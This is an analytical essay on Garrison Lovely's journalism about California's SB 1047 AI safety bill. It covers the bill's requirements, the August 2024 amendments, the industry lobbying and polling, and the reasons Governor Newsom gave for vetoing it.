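# Garrison Lovely's reporting on California's SB 1047, its veto and the laws that followed

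## What SB 1047 would have required, and how Lovely came to cover it

SB 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill, written by state senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, that covered the largest and most expensive AI models. It would have required companies training these models to take precautions against disasters on the scale of a mass-casualty event, and let the state sue those that did not. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

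Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, covered the fight over the bill for several magazines and for Lovely's own newsletter, Obsolete. In September 2026, OR Books published Lovely's book of the same name, subtitled *The AI Industry's Trillion-Dollar Race to Replace Us—and How to Stop It*. According to the announcement in Obsolete, the book draws on nearly three years of work and hundreds of conversations with researchers, advocates and industry insiders, and argues that people should stop building machines that replace human labour. Lovely therefore has a position on AI, and most of the articles on SB 1047 are open about it.

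### From the Jacobin cover story to Sacramento

Lovely had already taken this position in January 2024, in a cover story for the socialist magazine Jacobin. Two groups of AI critics had been at odds for years. One, often called the AI ethics camp, worries about harm that AI does today, such as discrimination. The other worries about "existential risk", the chance that future systems could wipe out humanity. Lovely argued that the two should see how much they had in common, because both faced a far stronger opponent in the tech industry, and ended the story with the line "it's capitalism versus humanity." The story compared the about $144 million that went to AI safety start-ups and nonprofits in 2022 with the roughly $94 million spent on AI lobbying in the United States in a single quarter of 2023. Those figures measure different things, but the imbalance is hard to dispute, because hundreds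 of billions of dollars were going into the industry itself.

SB 1047 was a rough test of the suspicion, held by some in the ethics camp, that companies talked up extinction to distract lawmakers from present harms and to shape the rules in their own favour. The safety camp had helped to write the bill (the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, co-sponsored it), and nearly all companies in the industry opposed it. In Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*, Lovely explained that a licensing scheme might favour established companies, but no company wants more liability, meaning legal responsibility to pay for harm it has caused. That is a fair point about this bill, but it doesn't quite rule out the suspicion, since a company could welcome talk of extinction and still not want to be sued.

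Lovely's articles on the bill mix reporting and argument in different proportions:

- 15 August 2024, The Nation. Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, interviewed Wiener and the bill's sponsors and went through the opponents' claims. This is reporting, built around an openly argued thesis.
- 16 August 2024, Obsolete. The newsletter post on the industry as "biggest blocker" is mostly opinion, with some fresh reporting on amendments from the day before.
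- September 2024, The Verge. The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) published three letters to the governor for the first time. This is news reporting.
- 24 September 2024, The Verge. Lovely (2024), in *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill*, reported on the film industry's support. This too is news reporting.

Lovely also wrote about the bill for The American Prospect and The Guardian, and returned to it in Jacobin after the veto.

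### The bill that reached the governor

The Nation article describes the bill as it stood before major amendments, which an Assembly committee approved the day the article appeared. The description below follows the final version, as found in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an unofficial copy in an online archive of AI laws.

The bill would have applied to developers of "covered models", defined until 2027 as models whose training both took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. According to Lovely, no known model had yet used that much computing power. A company that further trained someone else's covered model would have taken on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency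 would have updated the computing thresholds, while the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation.

The bill required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or "materially enabling" a catastrophic harm ("critical harm" in the bill's wording). This was their central duty. Before training began, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol, a plan for managing the model's risks. The developer could choose what went into the plan, but the protections in it had to amount to reasonable care if carried out. The plan also had to describe how the developer would test the model, and be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer then had to follow the plan, publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full one on request.

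Before releasing a model, a developer would also have had to assess whether it could cause catastrophic harm, keep records of the tests and put safeguards in place. The bill would have barred release if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. A senior officer would have had to sign an annual statement to the attorney general, and the company would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work).

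Developers would also have had to be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown", a requirement that opponents emphasized heavily. It covered training and copies of the model that the developer controlled, but not copies that others had downloaded and were running on their own machines.

The bill's whistleblower section would have prohibited developers from blocking or punishing employee reports to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner if the employee had reasonable cause to believe the company was breaking the bill's safety rules. The same protection would have applied if the employee had reasonable cause to believe a model posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, even if the company had broken no law and even if the model was too small for the rest of the bill to apply. The bill counted contractors and some unpaid advisers as employees.

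The attorney general could have sued over any violation, seeking ordinary and punitive damages or an injunction, a court order to stop or to comply. Developers would have faced financial penalties only if the violation had caused death, injury, or theft of or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, the penalty was capped at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. The cap rose to 30 percent for later violations.

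### A worked example: $600 million in damage

Suppose a developer spends $200 million on computing power to train a covered model. A year after release, criminals use the model to attack an electricity network, causing $600 million in damage. Is the developer liable?

Lovely summarizes a catastrophic harm as a mass-casualty event or at least $500 million in damage. That is a reasonable shorthand, but under the bill the $500 million counted only if the damage came about in certain ways. One was a cyberattack on critical infrastructure in which the model either carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it. Another was a model acting with little human oversight and doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill also covered other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity. An attack on an electricity network would fit the first category if the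 model gave precise instructions for it. A faulty accounting tool that cost its users $600 million would probably fit none of them.

Under the bill, harm doesn't count if the criminals got from the model only what an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere, or if they combined the model with other software and the model contributed nothing material to the attack.

If the harm does count, the case turns on reasonable care. A court would look at four things, none of them conclusive:

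1. how good the developer's safety plan was
2. how faithfully the developer followed it
3. how the plan and its execution compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models
4. how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risk

Two developers could each face a $600 million disaster and have very different defences. The first has a strong defence because it tested its model for hacking ability, found some, and added safeguards as good as its competitors', even though attackers found a clever way around them. The second promised those tests in its plan but skipped them to make a launch date. If the attorney general can show that the skipped tests led to the damage, it has very little defence.

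The second developer's penalty would be at most $20 million, a tenth of its computing costs. Damages would be the larger threat, since they could in principle approach the full $600 million, with punitive damages on top. The bill voided contract clauses that would have shifted this liability to the developer's customers.

The $500 million figure described the kind of disaster developers would have had to guard against, not the damage required before the state could sue. Obsolete describes the bill as "kicking in" at that sum, which is slightly inaccurate, because a developer that skipped its promised tests and so caused $5 million of property damage could also have faced a penalty.

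### The August amendments

Much of this came from amendments that the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved on 15 August. They entered the bill on 19 August, and a smaller round followed on 22 August. According to Lovely, supporters feared a veto and weakened the bill to reduce the industry's opposition.

Earlier versions of the bill required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause catastrophic harm. The final version required "reasonable care", which was easier to meet. That standard concerns the company's conduct, which courts already judge in ordinary negligence cases, rather than how the model turns out. The earlier standard was less absolute than its critics suggested, since the text expressly said that it did not mean certainty.

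The amendments also removed the Frontier Model Division, a proposed regulator for the most advanced models. Part of its work would instead go to the Government Operations Agency, which would issue guidance and binding rules for audits, and to a new nine-member board, which would have to approve them.

The third change, which companies cared about most, limited pre-harm enforcement, the power to penalise a developer for breaking the safety rules before any harm occurs. Earlier versions gave the attorney general that power in general terms. The final bill kept it only for imminent threats, though injunctions remained available for any violation. Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, noted that some advocates saw the result as a watered-down compromise. The changes won over others, including Samuel Hammond, a think-tank fellow who had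 opposed the bill and now called it "a very reasonable bill."

### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

Many of these changes trace back to a letter from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the committee's chair, Buffy Wicks, that it did not support the bill as it stood but would if the legislature made all of its proposed changes. Its main argument was that nobody yet knew the best way to prevent an AI catastrophe, so a state agency that prescribed methods might well prescribe the wrong ones. Anthropic preferred an approach it called deterrence, in which companies would write their own plans and be held liable if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the final text.

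| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | In the final bill? |
|---|---|
| Limit pre-harm enforcement to missing or ignored plans, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Mostly. Penalties needed harm or an imminent threat, but injunctions covered any violation |
| Make the quality of the plan a factor in judging reasonable care | Yes |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes, though other bodies took over some of its work |
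| Drop rules on uniform pricing of computing power and models | Yes |
| Drop references to perjury | Yes |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud-computing customers | No |
| Narrow the whistleblower section and exclude contractors | No |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | No, 72 hours stayed |
| Remove the catch-all category of catastrophic harm | No |

The final bill was more lenient on penalties than Anthropic had proposed. Anthropic was willing to let the state enforce the basic duty to write and publish a plan even if no harm had occurred. Under the final text, a company that never published a plan would have faced a court order, but no civil penalty unless harm or imminent danger followed.

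Obsolete judged that Anthropic had got most of what it wanted. It also published a list of Anthropic's unmet requests, supplied by the AI safety researcher Michael Cohen. The list included making audits optional, although the July letter's list of changes does not mention audits. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the version the company had proposed. The letter, signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but added that "we are not certain of this", and it did not ask Newsom to sign the bill. Amodei expected the burden on companies like Anthropic to be manageable, and he valued the duty to be honest with the public about safety plans, which no law then imposed. He still worried that the audit rules could indirectly become prescriptive regulation and that the attorney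 general could seek injunctions before any harm occurred.

Anthropic was more critical of SB 1047 a year later, when it endorsed Wiener's successor bill, SB 53, and complained that "prescriptive technical mandates" had plagued the earlier attempt. That complaint seems at odds with the August 2024 letter, which had described the required safety plans as flexible, with their details left to the companies.

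### Did the amendments gut the bill?

Lovely, who disclaimed any legal training, wrote that the loss of pre-harm enforcement sounded worse than it was, relying on Cohen's prediction that "fancy lawyers will scare most companies into complying."

The text gives this some support, since audits, signed statements and injunctions all applied even if no harm had occurred. Lovely understated the remaining penalties. He said they required catastrophic harm or an imminent risk, but in the final version any injury or property damage from a violation was enough. Still, Cohen's prediction is a guess about how companies behave, and the veto meant that nobody could test it. Deterrence also works worst on a company that doesn't believe the danger is real. Anthropic had presented it as a selling point that sceptics could choose, at their own peril, not to guard against risks they didn't believe in. Cohen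 found that line "jaw-dropping", and it is a weakness, because other people would be in danger too. A big enough catastrophe could also cost more than its developer could pay.

### The votes

Published accounts disagree about the final votes, so this section gives the official counts. The Senate first passed the bill on 21 May by 32 to 1, according to the June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024). The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August by 48 to 16, according to the roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), which lists how each member voted. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9, according to the legislative history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which also lists 15 Assembly members as not voting.

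In mid-August Lovely wrote that the bill had flown through the legislature "nearly unopposed". That was true of the Senate in May. By the end of August the bill had 48 votes in the 80-seat Assembly, a comfortable majority but six short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

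## The campaign against the bill, January to August 2024

Opponents needed only a veto to stop SB 1047, even if the legislature passed it. Obsolete pointed out that California's lawmakers had not overridden a veto since 1979. By mid-August most of the pressure was on Newsom.

Wiener published an outline in September 2023 and introduced the bill in February 2024. The campaign against it began with letters about its text, and by May trade groups were attacking its definitions. The dispute intensified after the Senate passed the bill on 21 May. In June Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains new start-ups, wrote to two Assembly committee chairs, according to *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), a Politico report. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm known as a16z, also published an open letter. Wiener answered both firms on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate,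 inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), and Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August with a 14-page response from its chief legal officer.

Lovely's article in The Nation on 15 August challenged the opponents' claims. *Tech Industry Uses Push Poll to Stop California AI Bill* (Lovely, 2024), published in The American Prospect on 28 August, covered the lobbying and the polls.

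### Would developers have to prove their models harmless?

According to Lovely, a16z told the public that developers faced an "unobtainable requirement" to "certify that their AI models cannot be used to cause harm." NVCA (2024), the venture capital industry's association, similarly wrote of certifying a model "entirely free of potential hazards", and R Street's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* said that developers would have to "guarantee" against misuse.

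This was false. The bill then required "reasonable assurance", which, by its own definition, "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty." Lovely quoted that definition to rebut a16z. The think tank Brookings did the same in *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), and judged that the misreading had probably helped get the standard removed from the bill in August.

Opponents had a better argument when they said the bill was vague. In its August letter, a16z quoted the same sentence and complained that the bill gave no other guidance on what "reasonable assurance" meant. In May, SIIA (2024), a software industry association, had objected that the bill counted a capability as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model. Requiring developers to account for such modifications is a heavy demand, though far short of requiring them to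 prove a model harmless.

The switch to "reasonable care" did not satisfy everyone. Rinehart (2024), in *California’s SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape*, borrowed a calculation from an online commenter. Under a traditional test for negligence, a company must take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. If an AI disaster would cause a loss of $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, and its probability is 10 percent, the company must take any precaution costing less than $10 trillion. This absurd result comes from the assumed 10 percent. At a probability of one in a million, the limit is $100 million. The commenter also conceded that no such case would reach a court in that form.

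### Could founders go to jail?

Y Combinator warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software." The bill at that point required companies to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Perjury in California means wilfully stating something one knows to be false, so a founder who guessed wrong about a model would not have committed a crime. Wiener made this point in July, and Brookings agreed. Lovely listed Y Combinator's claim among the critics' hyperbole but did not discuss the law.

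The narrower statement from a16z, that the bill would create "in some cases criminal liability", was accurate, because someone who lied in a certification could have been prosecuted. Wiener nevertheless called it misleading. The firm's lawyers accepted that he was "generally correct" about intent, but argued that executives would have to swear to forecasts, such as how much harm a model might enable. They said the executives' own lawyers would then tell them to list every conceivable danger, making the documents less useful. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, Lengerich, a start-up founder, said that perjury suits statements about the past better than predictions about a general-purpose technology. This objection to the drafting was reasonable, and the August amendments met it by dropping perjury.

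### Would the bill kill open-source AI?

Developers of open-source models publish them for anyone to download and change. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, warned that without open-source models "AI start-ups will just die." Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist at Stanford, predicted in a commentary for Fortune that the shutdown requirement, or "kill switch", would "devastate the open-source community" (Li, 2024).

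Lovely answered that Wiener had never meant the requirement to cover open-source models and had amended the bill to make that clear. The June amendment was less clear. It limited the requirement to "covered model derivatives" under the developer's control, a term that included unmodified copies, but the same definition also listed "a covered model" with no such limit. Lawyers at a16z pointed this out on 2 August. Brookings tested four of the opponents' claims and found this one ambiguous and the other three wrong. The legislature added the missing words only in the August amendments. Li and a16z therefore had a defensible reading of the text, and Lovely dismissed it too quickly.

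A stronger objection than the one about the switch concerns liability for publishing open models. According to Brookings, a determined person could strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore decide that publishing a dangerous model was itself a failure of reasonable care, and companies that feared such a verdict might stop publishing. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made a similar argument in a 7 August letter to Wiener, which the committee's Democrats published.

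Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), who supported the bill's aims, also worried that it would harm open-source developers. In Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, the law professor Mark Lemley still expected the amended bill to place a "significant burden" on them. Brookings replied that ordinary negligence law may already expose developers to the same risk, in which case the bill would have changed little. Nobody knows how many models companies would have held back under the bill.

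### Would it crush start-ups?

A16z presented itself as the champion of "little tech". But the bill's main duties began at $100 million in training costs, and Lovely asked how a start-up could afford a record-size training run but not a safety plan. Brookings said the claim that the bill directly covered small companies was perhaps the most widespread misrepresentation.

In its August letter, Andreessen Horowitz replied that several of its start-ups had raised well over $100 million. Many AI companies have, but money raised is not the cost of training one model. The firm also wrote, mistakenly, that at least three existing models already exceeded the bill's threshold. It compared the original training of models such as Meta's Llama 3.1 with the lower threshold for further training, when the threshold for original training was 10^26 operations. Rinehart, an opponent of the bill, estimated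 that training Google's Gemini Ultra took about half that many.

According to Brookings, the firm was also wrong to claim that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model, because it had misread the definition of "developer".

The indirect effects are more debatable. Start-ups often build on models that larger companies give away, and would suffer if those companies stopped. They could also lose a model they depended on if a court ordered its developer to shut it down.

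Wiener also misdescribed the bill in the July letter, telling the two firms that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs." At that point, the bill still allowed penalties before any harm.

### Would companies leave California?

Y Combinator argued that the bill would not cover companies outside California, so others would leave the state. Wiener replied in a letter that it covered any developer doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were, but he cited no clause in support. Lovely repeated Wiener's claim as fact in both articles. a16z's lawyers noted that no clause tied the bill's duties to doing business in California, and that courts presume a state's laws do not apply outside its borders. Whether moving would have helped a company was therefore an open legal question.

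The evidence that companies would have left California was weak. The firm cited Tesla and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which had moved their headquarters to Texas, but did not link either move to AI rules. It also cited Apple and Meta, which had withheld some AI products from the European Union, though withholding products is different from relocating. Researchers at leading AI companies told The American Prospect that talk of an exodus was "bullshit" and "complete nonsense", though researchers rarely decide where a company has its offices. The prediction was never tested because the bill was vetoed.

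### Did a16z "brazenly lie"?

Lovely wrote that a16z's founders and partners had "brazenly lied about what the bill does", and gave the certification claim and the kill switch as the main examples. His accusation is better supported on certification. According to *Lies and deception*, an article that Lovely's newsletter also carried, the bill already contained the sentence ruling out a requirement of certainty when a16z claimed that developers must "prove" their models safe. The firm's own lawyers had quoted that sentence by 2 August. a16z had the stronger argument about the wording on the kill switch until the August amendments.

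Lovely documented that a16z misstated the bill, in at least one case contradicting its plain text. But a lie also requires the speaker to know that the statement is false, and Lovely produced no evidence of what the partners believed, so the claim that they lied is an inference. Martin Casado, an a16z partner who had campaigned hard against the bill, admitted an interest but not dishonesty when he told Fortune (2024) that December, "clearly I've got a bias", and complained that venture capitalists were leading the debate on regulation.

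### Lobbyists and trade groups

In the Prospect, Lovely relayed a Fast Company report that a16z had hired Jason Kinney to lobby Newsom for a veto. Kinney had hosted the birthday party at the French Laundry restaurant where Newsom notoriously broke the state's COVID rules. Y Combinator, lobbying formally in California for the first time, also hired someone with close ties to the governor. Both firms had invested in OpenAI, and a16z had also invested in Facebook, which fit poorly with their claim to speak for "little tech." Lovely established who the firms hired, but not what the lobbyists told Newsom or whether they influenced his decision.

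Large companies could leave much of the arguing against the bill to trade associations. TechNet, whose members included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta, opposed the bill and said the federal government was already dealing with AI safety. Lovely objected that Republicans had promised to block meaningful federal legislation. Membership of TechNet is weak evidence of a company's own view, since Anthropic was a member while it negotiated for a version of the bill it could support. Google and Meta also opposed the bill openly, as did OpenAI from 14 August. A Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that the company was neutral but preferred a national law.

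### Fei-Fei Li's article

Li's article appeared in Fortune on 6 August, and CalChamber's *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation* promoted it to the state's businesses the next day. Neither the article nor its author note mentioned that a16z had invested in Li's new AI company. Goldman (2024) had reported the investment in Fortune in May, but readers should still have been told about it in an article that repeated several of a16z's arguments.

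Lovely went further and accused Li of "parroting" the firm. Li had her own reasons, including that computer science students need open models to study, and people with no evident link to a16z shared that worry. Other parts of her article were weak. She wrote that developers could not "predict every possible use" of a model, but Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the bill required only reasonable safeguards against a few very serious harms. Li also complained that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes. Wiener had already told Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, that other bills dealt with those and that "you can't do everything in one bill."

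Li addressed conflicts of interest in a statement after the veto, when critics questioned her part in a new state effort on AI safeguards. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) reports that she said it would be "ironic" to write safeguards without the experts who build AI. She added that if start-up leaders and academics had a conflict of interest, so did the leaders of Big Tech, who had the most say. This is a fair case for including people like Li, but it doesn't explain why the Fortune article left out the investment.

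### The letter from eight Democrats

On 15 August eight Democratic members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom asking him to veto the bill if it passed. Lofgren organized the letter, and the next two signatures were Anna Eshoo's and Ro Khanna's. All three represented parts of Silicon Valley. Obsolete called the letter "full of industry talking points", and Lovely later reported in The Guardian that an a16z partner had been the first to publish it. Nancy Pelosi came out against the bill on 16 August.

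The members made at least one plain error, writing that developers would have to follow federal testing guidance that did not yet exist. *Setting the Record Straight*, the supporters' reply, noted that the bill contained no such requirement and that the federal standards agency had issued guidance in July. But the members also made a serious argument that the tests and standards needed to carry out the bill were still immature. House Science Committee Democrats repeated this argument to the Assembly's speaker. Lovely answered that companies urged caution about rules while racing to build the AI systems themselves.

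Lovely also looked at the money. Using data from OpenSecrets, which tracks political donations, Lovely took the 20 largest career contributors to each of the three leading signatories and added up the gifts linked to the industry:

- $2.7 million from leading AI companies and AI investors
- $1.5 million from software companies in industry groups that opposed the bill

The total of $4.2 million was nearly half of what the three had received from their top-20 contributors. Google accounted for almost $1 million.

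These figures include donations from the companies' employees, many of whom may be the members' constituents. "Nearly half" refers only to top-20 contributors, not to everything the three raised, and career totals include money given long before SB 1047 existed. Lovely also gave no comparison with Silicon Valley politicians who did not sign. The figures show close financial ties between the three and the industry, which voters might well want to know about, but they do not show that anyone signed because of a donation.

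### What the polls found

Lovely repeatedly described the bill as popular, and nearly all the polling behind that claim came from the bill's supporters. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), conducted for the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, found 77 percent support in May. Its question described the bill's safety tests and gave no argument against them. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which favours regulation, included arguments from both sides in its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) in July and its *Poll* in August. It then wrote the questions for *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* with Dean Ball, a policy researcher who opposed the bill. Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024) reported the results of a poll by the California Chamber of Commerce, which also opposed the bill.

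| Dates in 2024 | Poll | Arguments in the question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–22 May | David Binder Research | None against | 77% | Not given |
| 9 July | AIPI | Both sides | 59% | 20% |
| 4–5 August | AIPI | Both sides | 65% | 25% |
| 9–12 August | Rosenblatt, for the Chamber | Against only | 28% | 46% |
| Late August | AIPI, as reported in The American Prospect | Both sides | 70% | Not given |
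| 13–14 September | AIPI, with Ball | Both sides | 62% | 25% |

The Chamber's poll differed from the others because of its wording. The pollsters told respondents that SB 1047 would make "small startup companies" risk "tens of millions of dollars in fines" for not following orders from "state bureaucrats". Fines of that size were possible, but only for companies with computing bills of at least $100 million, a tenth of which is $10 million. An earlier question had also told respondents that AI could bring California up to 11 million jobs. Lovely fairly called it a push poll, a survey whose wording steers people towards one answer. The Chamber said the wording came from the bill. The Prospect later corrected a different part of the article, which had wrongly suggested that an a16z partner saw the poll data early.

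Accounts of the September poll of 1,018 likely voters give different figures because they cite different questions. Lovely reported 62 percent support for the bill, which 25 percent opposed. Other accounts gave 54 percent to 28, from a later question that asked which side's arguments people agreed with more, after a fuller version of the case against the bill. When a further question named well-known supporters and opponents, the lead for the bill's side narrowed again, to 48 percent to 33.

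The evidence is weaker for Lovely's later claim in The Guardian that support "rose over time." Support increased from 59 to 65 percent between July and early August, but the margin of error on the difference between those two polls is roughly seven points. The September figure was lower than the late-August one, though the wording had changed. Support appeared higher nationally, with four in five registered voters wanting Newsom to sign, according to Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), but a co-sponsor of the bill had paid for the poll. The question in YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) opened with nearly the same description of the safety tests as the May survey.

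Support for the bill in polls also did not necessarily mean that voters would punish legislators who opposed it. In AIPI's July survey, 47 percent said a legislator's support for SB 1047 would make no difference to their vote, 38 percent said it would make them more likely to vote for that legislator, and 16 percent said it would make them less likely.

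## The September decision and the dispute over Newsom's motives

Newsom had until 30 September 2024 to sign or veto SB 1047. KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, reported that industry insiders for and against the bill, local members of Congress and Hollywood lobbied his office heavily.

### Support from actors and women's groups

On 11 September The Verge published letters to Newsom from three groups whose main work had little to do with AI catastrophes. SAG-AFTRA, a union of about 160,000 actors and other performers, called the bill "a measured first step". The National Organization for Women (NOW), the largest feminist organization in the country, with around 500,000 members, argued that the dangers experts warned of would fall disproportionately on women and other vulnerable groups. Both NOW and Fund Her, a political action committee that helps elect progressive women in California,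 compared AI with social media, which had also developed largely without regulation.

This support was unusual because the groups had little to gain directly. SB 1047 did nothing about deepfakes or digital replicas, AI imitations of a performer's voice or appearance, which had been a major sticking point in the 2023 actors' strike. The union was following 18 other state and federal AI bills, mostly on subjects like these. According to Lovely, it had never before thrown its weight behind an AI bill that didn't directly concern its own industry. NOW's president, Christian Nunes, told Lovely that she saw the bill as part of a broader effort to hold big tech companies accountable. (The story at first listed Yann LeCun, a prominent opponent, among the bill's supporters. The Verge corrected the error.)

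On 24 September more than 125 Hollywood figures, including Jane Fonda, Pedro Pascal and Shonda Rhimes, published their own letter urging Newsom to sign the bill. The union's president, its chief negotiator and 12 members of its national board also signed the letter. The signatories reminded Newsom, "We are your supporters. We voted for you." Hollywood had backed him in 2021, when opponents forced a vote on removing him from office, and the director J.J. Abrams, who signed the letter, gave $32,400 to his 2022 campaign.

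Dean Ball, a policy researcher who opposed the bill, doubted that the actors cared about catastrophic risk. *SB 1047 our side of the story*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post based on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, quotes him as writing that they knew little about the subject and liked anything that "hurts AI". The comedian Adam Conover partly fits this description. In a video backing the bill, he dismissed much of the talk of a robot uprising as "fluff", but also said that the industry's billionaires were causing real risks. Lovely's source, an anonymous person in contact with the celebrities, said that many of them had read the whole bill and that one of them had written the letter. Ball said that Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, had recruited the actors. Both accounts could be true, since actors who were recruited could still have read the bill and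 written the letter.

### Dreamforce and the charge of misdirection

The week before the Hollywood letter, Newsom made his first direct comments on the bill in an interview with Salesforce founder Marc Benioff at Dreamforce, the software company's annual conference. Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* describes Benioff as a close personal friend of the governor.

Newsom said he felt a deep responsibility to address some of the more extreme concerns about AI. But he also worried about the bill's "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", and wanted California to keep dominating the industry. He asked which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, and said, "I can't solve for everything". Just before the interview, he had told the Los Angeles Times that he had not decided. Lovely judged that Newsom was leaning towards a veto, and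 Newsom did later veto the bill.

Newsom had also recently signed two bills on digital replicas during a visit to the actors' union in Los Angeles, SAG-AFTRA reported. AB 2602 voids contract clauses that permit a replica of a performer without a reasonably specific description of its intended uses, unless a lawyer or union represented the performer. AB 1836 restricts the use of dead performers' replicas in films and recordings without prior consent.

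Lovely's anonymous source said that some of the celebrities felt Newsom had "played them". They suspected that he had signed the two bills with great fanfare so that people would think he had dealt with AI, and that he would then veto the bill they considered the most important. The source said others still had faith in him. Newsom vetoed the bill five days later.

The veto is not evidence that Newsom had planned a deception. The union had been a driving force behind the replica bills, so he had ordinary political reasons to sign them. He did, however, use the signed bills to defend the veto. The Office of the Governor of California's press release that day, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), highlighted the 17 AI bills he had signed in the past month (its list has 18). His spokesperson made a similar point to Politico. Some supporters were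 not impressed. In *Gov. Newsom Fails to Protect Women*, NOW's statement on the veto, Nunes complained that she did not expect such arguments from a progressive leader.

### The reasons in the veto message

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with the bill's supporters that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted" and accepted that the state might have to act without Congress. His objections were to the bill's approach.

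The best-known objection was that a model's size is a poor measure of its danger. Newsom wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". He had a point, because a model's budget doesn't determine what it can do. But the cost threshold also exempted the start-ups that opponents said the bill would crush.

Lovely (2024), in *Californians want controls on AI*, published in The Guardian on 16 October, treated Newsom's argument as absurd because he had vetoed a bill for leaving out small models and so left the large ones unregulated too. Others were harsher. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI as thezvi, noted that Newsom had worried about a chilling effect on smaller developers only weeks before, and now objected that the bill didn't cover them. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that Newsom could have asked Wiener for a broader bill at any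 time, or signed this one and extended it later.

These critics have the stronger argument, although they simplified what Newsom wrote. Lovely described him as calling for "comprehensive" regulation, a word that appears in the press release but not in the veto message. In the message, Newsom asked for rules based on a system's actual risks, not for the legislature to apply SB 1047's rules to every small model. Risk-based rules might have been lighter for some large models and stricter for some small ones.

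Newsom also objected that the bill ignored where and how people use a model. He said it did not consider whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. That wording is misleading because the bill's duties fell on developers. A shop that used a large model to answer customers' questions would not have had to write a safety plan.

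The idea behind the objection has serious defenders. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, told KQED that the bill's fundamental mistake was to regulate the technology instead of its harmful applications. Regulating applications works well when, for example, a hospital uses AI to choose treatments, because a regulator can inspect the hospital. It works badly for the disasters that SB 1047 was about. Astral Codex Ten gave the example of terrorists who adapt a model that Meta has published. The terrorists are unlikely to obey a rule for users, but Meta could take precautions before publishing. Rules on uses can also be burdensome. Even Ball warned against them and noted that would-be state contractors in California already had to document all their uses of generative AI.

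Newsom also feared that a law covering only the largest models would give the public a false sense of security. The same objection could apply to almost any partial safety law, including some he signed. AB 2655, which he had signed within the previous month, required platforms to remove or label deceptive election content only if they had at least a million users in California. The comparison is imperfect, because the number of users measures fairly directly how far a fake can spread, while training cost is only a rough guide to a model's abilities. Still, Newsom evidently did not consider a size threshold reason enough to veto a law.

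Newsom opened his veto message by boasting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but he gave the harm to innovation only half a sentence. He did not mention start-ups or open-source developers, whom he had talked about at Dreamforce, or estimate what the bill would cost anyone.

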